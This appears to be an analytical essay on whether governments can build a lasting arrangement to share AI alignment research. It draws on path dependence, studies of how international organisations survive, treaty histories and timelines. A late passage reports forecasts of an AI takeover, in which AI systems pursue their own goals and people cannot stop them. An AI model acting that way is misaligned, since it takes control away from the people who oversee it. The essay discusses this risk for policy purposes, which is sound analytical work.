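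Suppose some governments get a benefit of 5 from standard A and 2 from standard B, and the others get the reverse. Each government also gets 1 for every government already using the standard it picks, because they can compare results. At first, each picks the standard it prefers. But once A has four more users than B, even a government that prefers B does better with A, because the extra 4 outweighs the 3 it gives up. Every newcomer then picks A, and A's lead keeps growing.

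Which option wins depends on the order in which governments happen to choose. Arthur concluded that an economy can lock in a technology that isn't the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the result. Expectations can make this worse, since a government that expects one option to win may pick it before it has any lead.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, sets out the four conditions that Arthur thought produce this effect. All of them could arise in a sharing arrangement:

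| Condition | In a technology | In an arrangement to share alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | A factory's cost per item falls as it makes more | Governments have already paid for secure test sites |
| Learning | Users and makers get better with practice | Officials know how to clear results for release |
| Coordination | A product is more useful if others have it too | Partners can compare results only if they run the same tests |
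| Adapted expectations | Buyers pick the product they think will win | Laboratories prepare for the standard they expect others to adopt |

### An urn with two balls

Pierson illustrates the process with the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely, with a probability of 1/(n + 1). Nobody can therefore predict the final share of red balls, but in any single run the share settles down, because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds many.

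If the urn holds r red balls and b blue ones, the expected share of red after the next draw is

r/(r + b) · (r + 1)/(r + b + 1) + b/(r + b) · r/(r + b + 1) = r/(r + b)

This is the same as the present share, so the present share is also the best forecast of the final one. If the first ball drawn is red, the forecast for red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and blue still has a 1 in 4 chance of ending with the majority. If the first four are all red, blue's chance falls to 1 in 32. Once there are 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the forecast for red only from 1/2 to about 0.505.

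Now suppose that three-quarters of the balls are red, and someone who wants blue to win adds four blue balls by hand:

| Balls in the urn | Expected final share of blue | After adding four blue balls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 25% | 31.8% |
| 400 | 25% | 25.7% |

Governments can abandon a standard, and they have a reason to if it is bad. The urn model leaves out both facts, because no ball can be removed and neither colour is better than the other. Economists disagree about how often people stay with a bad choice when a better one is available, and their best-known dispute is about typewriter keyboards.

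### The keyboard dispute

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard became standard partly by accident. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices bought it because most typists knew it. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, retraining everyone would have been expensive. *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes a 1944 US Navy study in which, Dvorak reported, fourteen typists matched their old speeds after an average of 52 hours of training and were 74% faster by the end.

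Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. They pointed out that Dvorak's inventor was the Navy's expert on time and motion and stood to profit from his patent. In a 1956 government study, typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. They then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who also got extra training. Studies of keyboard design put Dvorak's advantage at between 2% and 6%, which is unlikely to persuade an office to retrain its staff.

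The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that people get stuck with a bad choice. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued more broadly, in Pierson's summary, that a mistake matters for policy only if somebody could have known better at the time, and that in a market somebody usually profits by correcting such a mistake. For example, the owner of a much better keyboard could have trained typists for free and earned the money back on sales.

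Pierson accepts much of this for products but not for political institutions. Nobody can patent a better treaty or sell shares in it, so few people would make money by replacing a bad one.

### Why political institutions are harder to replace

The economic historian Douglass North applied Arthur's four conditions to institutions in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). He argued that laws, organisations and habits grow up around one another, so that replacing one means adjusting many others. People also learn whatever skills the rules reward, even if those are the skills of piracy. Government secrecy has had decades to develop in this way. Officials have built careers on protecting secrets, and contractors have paid for secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Both are vested interests, meaning that they gain from present conditions and are organised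 to defend them.

Pierson gives further reasons why political institutions are hard to replace. A badly run ministry rarely loses the people it serves to a rival, as a badly run company may. It is also hard to tell which part of a political system is failing. Politicians face the drawbacks of a reform now, while the benefits may come after they have left office. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" that would arrive in 2010.

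Some politicians deliberately make institutions hard to change because they know their opponents may soon be in power. They write rules that neither side can easily undo, even though the rules also limit them. A legislature that passed a law requiring publication of alignment research could protect that law in the same way, for example by putting an independent board in charge of exemptions.

Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's study of very large American voluntary associations as evidence that organisations last. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten still had more than 1% of the population as members a century or more later. But the study covered only groups that had at some point reached that size, so it provides little evidence about the many that never did.

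Governments can sometimes order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting people to change at the same time. He thinks governments are much less likely to do this when switching takes a lot of money or effort. Britain's move required fairly little of either, yet British road signs still give distances in miles.

### States that bind themselves on purpose

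In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that leading states sometimes bind themselves to bind others. He studied the settlements after the Napoleonic Wars, the two world wars and the Cold War. The winner of a major war is unusually powerful but expects its advantage to shrink, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It can therefore offer to limit its own power through shared institutions if the others accept an order that suits it. The leader then needs less force to maintain the order, and the institutions may keep serving its interests after its power declines.

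Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which worked through bodies such as NATO and the IMF. He thinks democracies can make such promises more believable because foreign governments can see how a democracy makes decisions and can lobby it.

An American president could offer China a similar bargain while the United States leads in AI. The United States would accept inspections and a duty to publish, and these rules would still bind China if it caught up. But Ikenberry assumes that the leading state expects to lose ground, as the United States did when it founded Intelsat, and American officials may not expect this in AI.

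Governments may also bind themselves because they fear what their successors will do. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik examined the talks that produced the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. New or recently restored democracies such as Italy and France favoured binding enforcement. Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian democracies opposed it, as did less democratic governments such as those of Greece and Turkey. Moravcsik reasoned that if democracies simply wanted to spread their values, the oldest ones would have pushed hardest for a strong court. He concluded that the new democracies wanted a foreign court to make a return to dictatorship harder, while the old ones saw little to gain.

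The convention bound governments less in practice than this suggests. The negotiators made the court's authority optional, and France didn't ratify the convention until 1974. The convention also didn't prevent a military coup in Greece in 1967. Facing suspension, Greece left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, in 1969 and returned after the regime fell in 1974.

Moravcsik's finding still suggests who might support a strong duty to share alignment research. A government that publishes its alignment research today but expects a more secretive successor has a reason to want such a duty, while one that trusts its agencies and expects to keep trusting them will mostly see the drawbacks.

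Realists, who think power largely determines what states do, doubt that any of this restrains a strong state for long. John Mearsheimer, the best-known of them, argues that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the most powerful states. The history of the IMF supports his view. Under the postwar monetary system, the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. In August 1971 Richard Nixon ended the exchange without consulting the IMF, and nobody could make him resume it. The recent American withdrawals from international bodies also support his view.

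*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that organisations tended to survive when the dominant state in a region left, and that many such states later rejoined, often after reforms. Organisations were more likely to die when a large share of their members left. This is mildly encouraging for a sharing arrangement that the United States might abandon, although the remaining members would have much less advanced research to exchange while it was out.

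### How long international organisations last

Many scholars have assumed that international organisations rarely die. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) checked this by tracing the fate of 561 of them. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined how many economic organisations were doing anything useful. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020) tested which features helped organisations survive.

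| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 | 218 (39%) had ended by 2015 |
| Gray | 70 economic organisations, 1948 to 2013 | About 52% alive, 38% "zombies" and 10% dead |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 organisations, 1815 to 2014 | 89 survived, 36 died, 16 had successors and 9 became part of another body |

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the 218 organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Of these, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with another body or became part of one, so an ending didn't always mean that governments had stopped cooperating. Another 58 dissolved and 48 fell out of use.

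Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end than most others. Of 19 that existed when the First World War began, only two ended during the war or in the decade after it. Six of ten economic organisations ended, as did both security organisations. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, survived and still exists.

An arrangement to share alignment research could resemble either kind of organisation. The network of national AI institutes may have improved its chances of survival by dropping "safety" from its name and committing itself to the science of measurement. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that the long-lived technical bodies had great practical value and little effect on the balance of power. A network that exchanged important alignment methods might affect that balance, and so be less likely to survive.

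In her study, Gray classed an organisation as dead in any year when it was inactive, and as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less with one another than a standard economic model predicted. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting in 1994 and didn't meet in full again for eighteen years.

Gray thinks that good staff with the freedom to make decisions keep an organisation alive. CARICOM, a Caribbean trade body, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organisation began. As the city became poorer and more violent, CARICOM found it harder to hire senior staff. An alignment body could also have serious difficulty attracting staff, since it would compete with AI companies for researchers.

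Trade is an imperfect measure of what an organisation achieves. The West African bloc ECOWAS did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper. In a later policy brief, Gray instead compares an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. Members of a sharing arrangement could similarly count the results they exchange each year, which would show a decline before anyone formally left.

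Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with more than 50 staff rarely died. Only four did, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Wars between members and shifts in their relative power didn't predict which organisations would die. Large secretariats may help organisations survive because their staff find compromises, look for new tasks and lobby for money. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and Debre and Dijkstra don't claim to have separated the two explanations. They also lacked exact staff numbers for a third of the sample.

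Even major international organisations sometimes die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identified 21 that have died since 1815, and *What Kills International Organizations?* found that outside shocks were a leading cause. A sudden advance in AI could be such a shock for an alignment network, especially if one member made the advance in secret.

None of these studies measured whether an organisation changed what its members did. The IMF survived Nixon's decision and took on other work, but it no longer held the United States to its promise to exchange dollars for gold. The network of AI institutes could last in the same way, since its members can stay in it while sharing very little.

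### The WTO's empty appeals court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows that a government can disable a strong legal commitment without withdrawing from it. Few international agreements have had stronger enforcement than the WTO rules that took effect in 1995. Under those rules, a country that thinks another has broken a trade agreement can ask for a panel to judge the dispute. The loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, whose ruling becomes final unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate with trade restrictions.

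However, all members must agree to appoint a judge. The United States refused to fill vacancies as judges' terms ended, and in December 2019 the court fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, so the ruling never becomes final. Governments have done this 25 times, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States did it in 2020, after a panel found that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules, and the tariffs stayed in place.

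American officials accuse the WTO's Appellate Body of inventing obligations that members never accepted, treating its earlier rulings as binding and missing its 90-day deadline (Do Hyun-jung, *이러려고 7년을 막았나*, 2026). Do suggests that the more important reason for American opposition is that many of the court's rulings limited how Washington could protect American industries. In September 2026 the United States blocked new appointments to the court for the 100th time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

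WTO members have discussed wider reforms since 2022, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The organisation's General Council met for two days in October 2026 and again reached no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The rest of the system still works to some extent. Members brought 22 new disputes in two years and settled several without an appeal, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to examine American tariffs, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. By March, 61 members, including China, had joined a substitute appeals system, which had decided two cases. The substitute binds governments that wanted an appeals court, but the United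 States, which disabled the original, hasn't joined.

The WTO still matters to its members, so a study of institutional survival would count it as surviving, but it has stopped doing what made its rules unusually binding. An inspectorate for alignment research would have the same weakness if every member had to approve its inspectors or its budget. Its founders could reduce the risk by keeping inspectors in office until members agreed on successors, and by renewing last year's budget automatically if members couldn't agree on a new one. A large member could still refuse to pay or to admit inspectors, but the others would have a clear breach to respond to.

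### Locking in the wrong thing

Governments could also make a sharing arrangement too hard to change. Suppose that in 2022 they had agreed to share research on RLHF, which helped create ChatGPT, and had built their common tests around chatbots' answers. By 2026, many of the urgent problems concerned AI agents that acted on real websites. But the governments would have had reasons to keep studying chatbots' answers, because they already had trained staff, funded laboratories and comparable results for that work.

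Institutions that are hard to change could also lock in one country's control. Since 1945, five countries have been able to veto most decisions of the United Nations Security Council. Any change to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five, so none of them can lose the veto against its will. Members have enlarged the council only once, in the 1960s. If the United States and China got permanent vetoes over an alignment body, other countries might never be able to remove those vetoes, even if they became leaders in AI. Intelsat avoided permanent American control because its founders had agreed in advance to renegotiate it.

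A weak standard can be just as hard to remove. In the 1990s, American export rules made companies use weak encryption in software they sold abroad. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many programs kept the weak option so they could still communicate with older ones. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers and websites to use it. A weak test for deception in AI models could survive in the same way if companies design their products to pass it and governments want to compare new results with old ones.

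### Clauses that reopen a bargain

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it. This keeps members from being stuck in a bad agreement, but it can also let a good one lapse. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, and they kept renewing the agreement. It lapsed in March 2026 because members couldn't reach a consensus, as Mail & Guardian reports. By May, 60 of the 166 members had backed a permanent ban on these duties among themselves.

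A sunset clause also makes cheating more attractive. In the repeated game described earlier, a government kept its promise if it put a weight of at least 0.5 on the next round, provided its partner noticed a breach after one round. Now suppose that members must renew the agreement every round, and that each time there is a probability p that they will. If they don't, both sides withhold their research. The condition becomes

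δp ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.5

If the chance of the race ending is 0.1 per round, δ is 0.855, and the promise holds only if p is at least about 0.59. If the chance is 0.3, p must be at least about 0.75. Less frequent renewals would do less harm, but doubts about the next renewal would still weaken the promise as its date approached.

A review clause requires members to discuss an agreement regularly but keeps it in force if they can't agree on changes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has used both a review clause and a fixed initial term. It took effect in 1970, and after 25 years its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and strengthened the reviews held every five years. In doing so, states without nuclear weapons gave up their chance to demand more disarmament in return for renewing the treaty. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended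 without an agreed statement, but the treaty stayed in force.

Debre and Dijkstra found no evidence that withdrawal, amendment or sunset clauses helped organisations survive. They had expected flexible organisations to last longer, because members could adapt them instead of replacing them. But only 36 organisations in the sample ceased to exist, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also combined sunset clauses and amendment procedures in a single measure, and their result doesn't show whether such clauses helped members correct mistakes.

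Members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can renegotiate its terms without putting the whole agreement at risk. They get a scientific assessment at least every four years. If they can't reach a consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

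An agreement on alignment research could put the duty to share in the main text and the list of methods and tests in an annex that members updated every year. Members could then more easily drop an outdated research approach or replace a weak test. But the United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries vote on which American and Chinese methods had to be published. If each insisted on a veto over changes to the annex, either could keep an outdated list in force.

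Governments could instead apply the sunset to secrecy. The duty to share would continue indefinitely, but each decision to withhold a result would expire after a year unless a senior official renewed it and gave reasons. The section of the Patriot Act that the NSA relied on to collect phone records in bulk was due to expire on 1 June 2015. Senate leaders wanted to renew it unchanged but couldn't get enough votes in time, so it lapsed. The next day, the Senate passed the law that ended bulk collection. If the section had been permanent, opponents would first have needed to persuade Congress to take up the issue.

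An expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider a secret. Congress renewed another surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Officials who had to decide whether to renew hundreds of secrecy decisions a year might approve most without reading them, so an outside board would need to check at least a sample.

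## How early an arrangement must be made

Review clauses and sunset clauses help only once governments have reached an agreement. If governments wait too long to negotiate one, the groups that would lose by sharing may be strong enough to block it. If they start too soon, they have to write rules for a technology whose effects they can't yet foresee.

### The case for acting early

Governments find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this argument about constitutions in 1985. They called the condition a "veil of uncertainty", meaning that the parties can't easily predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, applies their idea to international bargaining.

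Suppose a duty to share alignment research would leave the leading country 2 units worse off and the country behind it 4 units better off. A government that thinks it has an even chance of leading expects to gain 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2, or 1, so it signs. A government that puts its chance of leading at 80% expects to lose 0.8, so it refuses. Signing and refusing are equally good when the chance is two-thirds.

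Uncertainty about who will lead doesn't help if both governments are overconfident. If each put its own chance of leading at 70%, both would refuse an arrangement to share, although they can't both be right. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". A president who believes this has little reason to insure his country against falling behind.

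Waiting also gives opponents time to organise. In a large group, people benefit from lobbying whether or not they help pay for it, so many don't pay. A small group has less of this problem, because each member keeps a noticeable share of what the group wins. According to Econlib, the American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1982 that lobbies therefore accumulate in stable countries and slow their economies, and that war or upheaval can clear them away. He thought this helped explain why Japan and Germany grew so fast after the Second World War.

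A few agencies, contractors and companies gain from keeping alignment research secret, while nearly everyone would gain a little from safer AI. Olson's theory predicts that those few will organise sooner and lobby harder. But he noticed that Sweden had strong lobbies and grew well anyway. He explained that its unions and employers' associations were so broad that narrow demands would have hurt their own members. An association of all AI developers might similarly accept a duty to share more readily than the leading company would, because most of its members would receive more research than they gave.

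### The case for waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and he illustrated it with cars. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used them, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

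The dilemma is worse in some fields than in others. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulators have coped fairly well with new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, such as by burning fuel. They have also managed systems like civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators build in wide safety margins. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people use a technology, and loosely defined technologies such as AI. When officials must act before they understand a risk, Parson recommends rules they can later tighten or loosen, and more authority for technical bodies. He admits this takes some power away from elected legislatures.

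The hardest thing to know early in a sharing arrangement is how much a method will help a rival. American officials misjudged this in August 1945, when they published an official account of how the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication to justify the bomb's cost and show scientists what they could safely discuss. He wrongly thought the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

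Groves also cut a passage from the second edition about an unexpected problem in the reactors. Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the cut, which may have helped their own programme. A government that published an alignment method too freely couldn't take it back either, whereas one that wrongly withheld a method could still publish it later. This is a good reason to begin with the least sensitive research, but a much weaker reason to put off an agreement altogether.

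### An early success and an early failure

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and some of their claims overlapped. In 1948 the United States had proposed that the claimants govern the continent jointly, but most refused. A worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958 brought scientists from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to Antarctica. On 2 May 1958 the American government invited the other eleven to negotiate a treaty (Eisenhower, 1959, *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty*). All twelve signed it on 1 December 1959.

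The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty postponed settling the dispute over territory. *Antarctic Treaty (1961)* explains that countries could keep their claims, but none could make new ones or enlarge old ones while the treaty was in force. Countries without claims got an equal voice. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* summarises Article III as requiring members to exchange their scientific results from Antarctica and make them freely available. The full text requires this only as far as is practicable. Members may also inspect one another's stations at any time.

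Rivals therefore accepted both openness and inspection in Antarctica during the Cold War. They had few secrets and no mines there, so they gave up little by accepting either rule. The arrangement survived a harder test in the 1980s, when members began to consider mining seriously. They negotiated rules for it in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. Antarctica is good evidence that an early agreement can last, but weaker evidence that governments will make one about something they already value.

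Governments tried to control atomic energy at an even earlier stage of its development, and they failed. In July 1944, a year before the first bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. By the time Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

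Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs at the end of a series of stages. But the first stage was a survey of Soviet resources, so the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then backed out. The Soviet Union proposed that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and wanted to keep its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

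Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because the plan faced several obstacles at once. Soviet leaders would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure American leaders as a mortal threat. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw no reason to give it up. Historians think Stalin had already decided to build his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, though they warn that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is less well documented.

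The Baruch Plan came early in the history of atomic energy, but everyone already knew which country had the bomb. How early a proposal comes therefore matters little unless the parties are still unsure who will gain. The leading country would give up less by sharing alignment research than it would have under Baruch's plan, since it can publish a safety method and keep its most powerful systems.

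Congress was also writing the Atomic Energy Act in the same months, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this made international control a more partisan issue and took up the time of the scientists who supported it. Something similar could happen in 2027 if Congress debates AI bills while American officials negotiate with China.

### An early rulebook and a late one

In November 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to all humanity. Negotiators finished detailed rules for mining it in 1982, before anyone had mined it commercially. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) reports that the United States objected to limits on how much companies could mine and to giving each country one vote in the assembly that would set general policy. The United States also objected to requiring private miners to transfer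 technology to developing countries and to the Enterprise, an international mining company.

Ronald Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrialised countries signed but didn't ratify. New talks began in 1990, and in July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that prevails over the original rules wherever they conflict. It removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the governing council and let any three members of a small group of industrial countries block major decisions. India Environment Portal's *A treaty diluted* objects that this effectively gave industrialised countries control over the council's decisions.

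*The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) attributes the reopening to political, economic and ideological changes in the intervening years. Oxman adds that the talks grew more urgent in 1993, when it became clear that the convention would soon have enough ratifications to take effect without most industrialised countries. Smaller countries could put similar pressure on larger ones over AI by bringing rules into force among themselves. In the seabed case, though, the pressure only sped up talks that had already begun. The industrialised countries got most of what they wanted, and the US Senate still hasn't approved the convention.

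In these cases, compulsory transfer of technology comes closest to a duty to share valuable methods, but no company ever had to comply with it. The negotiators could not yet know what seabed mining would be worth, but they were already too late to avoid organised opposition, because American companies had invested in it. AI may be at a similar stage now.

The Montreal Protocol came much later in the life of its industry. Companies had been making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foams for decades when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Parson considers newly discovered kinds of harm like this one especially hard to regulate. In March 1985 governments signed a general convention that set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica.

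DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. It had been working on substitutes, and a global rule would create a market for them. The protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which was far less than was needed to protect the ozone layer. In 1990 governments changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996.

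An established industry therefore doesn't always prevent an agreement, especially if some of its members can profit from the new rules. AI companies that already test their models carefully might support a rule that required their rivals to do the same testing. Governments could also begin with weak duties and tighten them, as they did with CFCs. But they took five years to move from agreeing on a 50% cut to agreeing on a near-complete phase-out by 1996, and they would need enough time to tighten AI duties in the same way.

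### How long governments take

The following table gives the time from the first serious proposal to the date when each arrangement took legal effect:

| Arrangement | First proposal | In force | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | American invitation, May 1958 | June 1961 | 3.1 |
| Intelsat | Kennedy's invitation to other countries, July 1961 | August 1964 (interim agreements) | 3.1 |
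| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech to the UN, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3.6 |
| CERN | Louis de Broglie's message to a conference in Lausanne, December 1949 | September 1954 | 4.8 |
| Montreal Protocol | Nordic proposal to limit CFCs, 1983 | January 1989 | About 6 |
| ITER | Summit between Gorbachev and Reagan, November 1985 | October 2007 | 21.9 |
| Seabed rules | Malta's proposal, November 1967 | November 1994 | 27.0 |
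| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | |

None of the arrangements took effect in less than three years, and the median for the seven that succeeded is 4.8 years. These figures depend heavily on the choice of starting date. Counting from the American proposal of 1948, the Antarctic Treaty took almost thirteen years. The IAEA took eleven if it counts as the successor to the Baruch Plan, although the LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out that it was a much weaker body than Baruch had proposed.

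These are also mostly successes that people still remember, and a fair sample would include many more failed proposals. But governments can make pledges far more quickly. Gorbachev answered George H. W. Bush's nuclear pledge in eight days, and the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed on daily publication at a single meeting.

### How much time the forecasts leave

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thought the chance would be about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hoped the real figure was much lower because he didn't expect them to go that fast.

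In September, Paul Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he was saying that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow.

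Christiano says that all such numbers are personal opinions, since nobody has a model that could produce them. But he has some evidence of fast progress. Infobae reports that on a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, AI systems went from doing less than 2% of the work acceptably a year earlier to about 40% by November. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years.

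Other forecasts leave more time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have since moved much earlier, and many researchers now expect this within a decade.

If a government proposed a treaty in January 2027 and others moved as quickly as they did on Antarctica, it would take effect in about February 2030, a few months after Christiano's three years had passed. It would take effect in October 2031 at CERN's pace and at the end of 2048 at ITER's, which would be slightly too late even by the 2023 experts' forecast. Governments that take Christiano's forecast seriously would have to rely at first on pledges, national laws and existing institutions. Those that expect another decade of progress before the greatest dangers would still have time for a treaty,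 but not for many failed attempts.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that governments have a chance to agree now, and that each year there is a 20% probability that this chance disappears for good. After three years the probability that it is still there is 0.8³, or about 51%. After five years it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Nobody knows the true rate, so the table also shows what happens if it is lower or higher:

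| Probability per year that the chance closes | Still open after 3 years | Still open after 5 years | How much better the agreement must become to justify waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 11% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 25% |
| 40% | 22% | 8% | 67% |

The last column shows how much more valuable a later agreement must be to justify waiting for better knowledge. At the 20% rate, waiting a year reduces the chance of an agreement from certainty to 80%, so the later agreement must be worth at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much as the present one. Better knowledge of AI could easily improve an agreement by that much if its members could never change it. If they can amend it, they will get most of the improvement anyway, and waiting is much harder to justify.

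The illustration assumes that governments could reach an agreement today if they tried. If they couldn't, they would lose less by waiting, and they could use the time to improve inspection technology or draft an agreement.

### The interests already in place

By December 2026 the security agencies had gained a formal role in American AI policy through the National Security Agency's part in the classified testing of new models. A duty to publish would threaten the agencies' control over information, and they could oppose it in classified briefings that its supporters couldn't answer.

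Export controls on chips have given some people in both the United States and China a stake in keeping them. American officials regard the controls as one of their country's main advantages and would resist any deal that traded them away. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers who can't buy the best American products, so they would lose business if the controls ended.

AI companies have committed to enormous spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that OpenAI alone had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. To pay for this, a company has to keep releasing better models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. But a policy OpenAI adopted in 2025 allows it to relax its safety requirements if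 a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

Some of the industry's money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

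The idea of a race has become hard to dislodge. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Officials who have asked for money to win a race can't easily justify publishing anything that might help a rival.

These interests threaten different measures. A company with large debts has a strong reason to oppose a pause, but it would lose little by publishing a test for deception. It might even gain if the test prevented a rival from causing an accident that frightened customers. A security agency might accept a pause in commercial development but would fight hard to keep its own results secret. It is therefore probably already too late to impose a broad duty to publish without a fight from the agencies, but an arrangement could still cover many company results.

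### Signs that the question is still open

Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that in September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all called for a slower race to build superhuman AI. Amodei proposed that American laboratories slow down voluntarily and said companies could agree to spend more on alignment. Altman promised to let independent auditors monitor OpenAI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) adds that Amodei's plan included capability thresholds and outside evaluators working inside companies.

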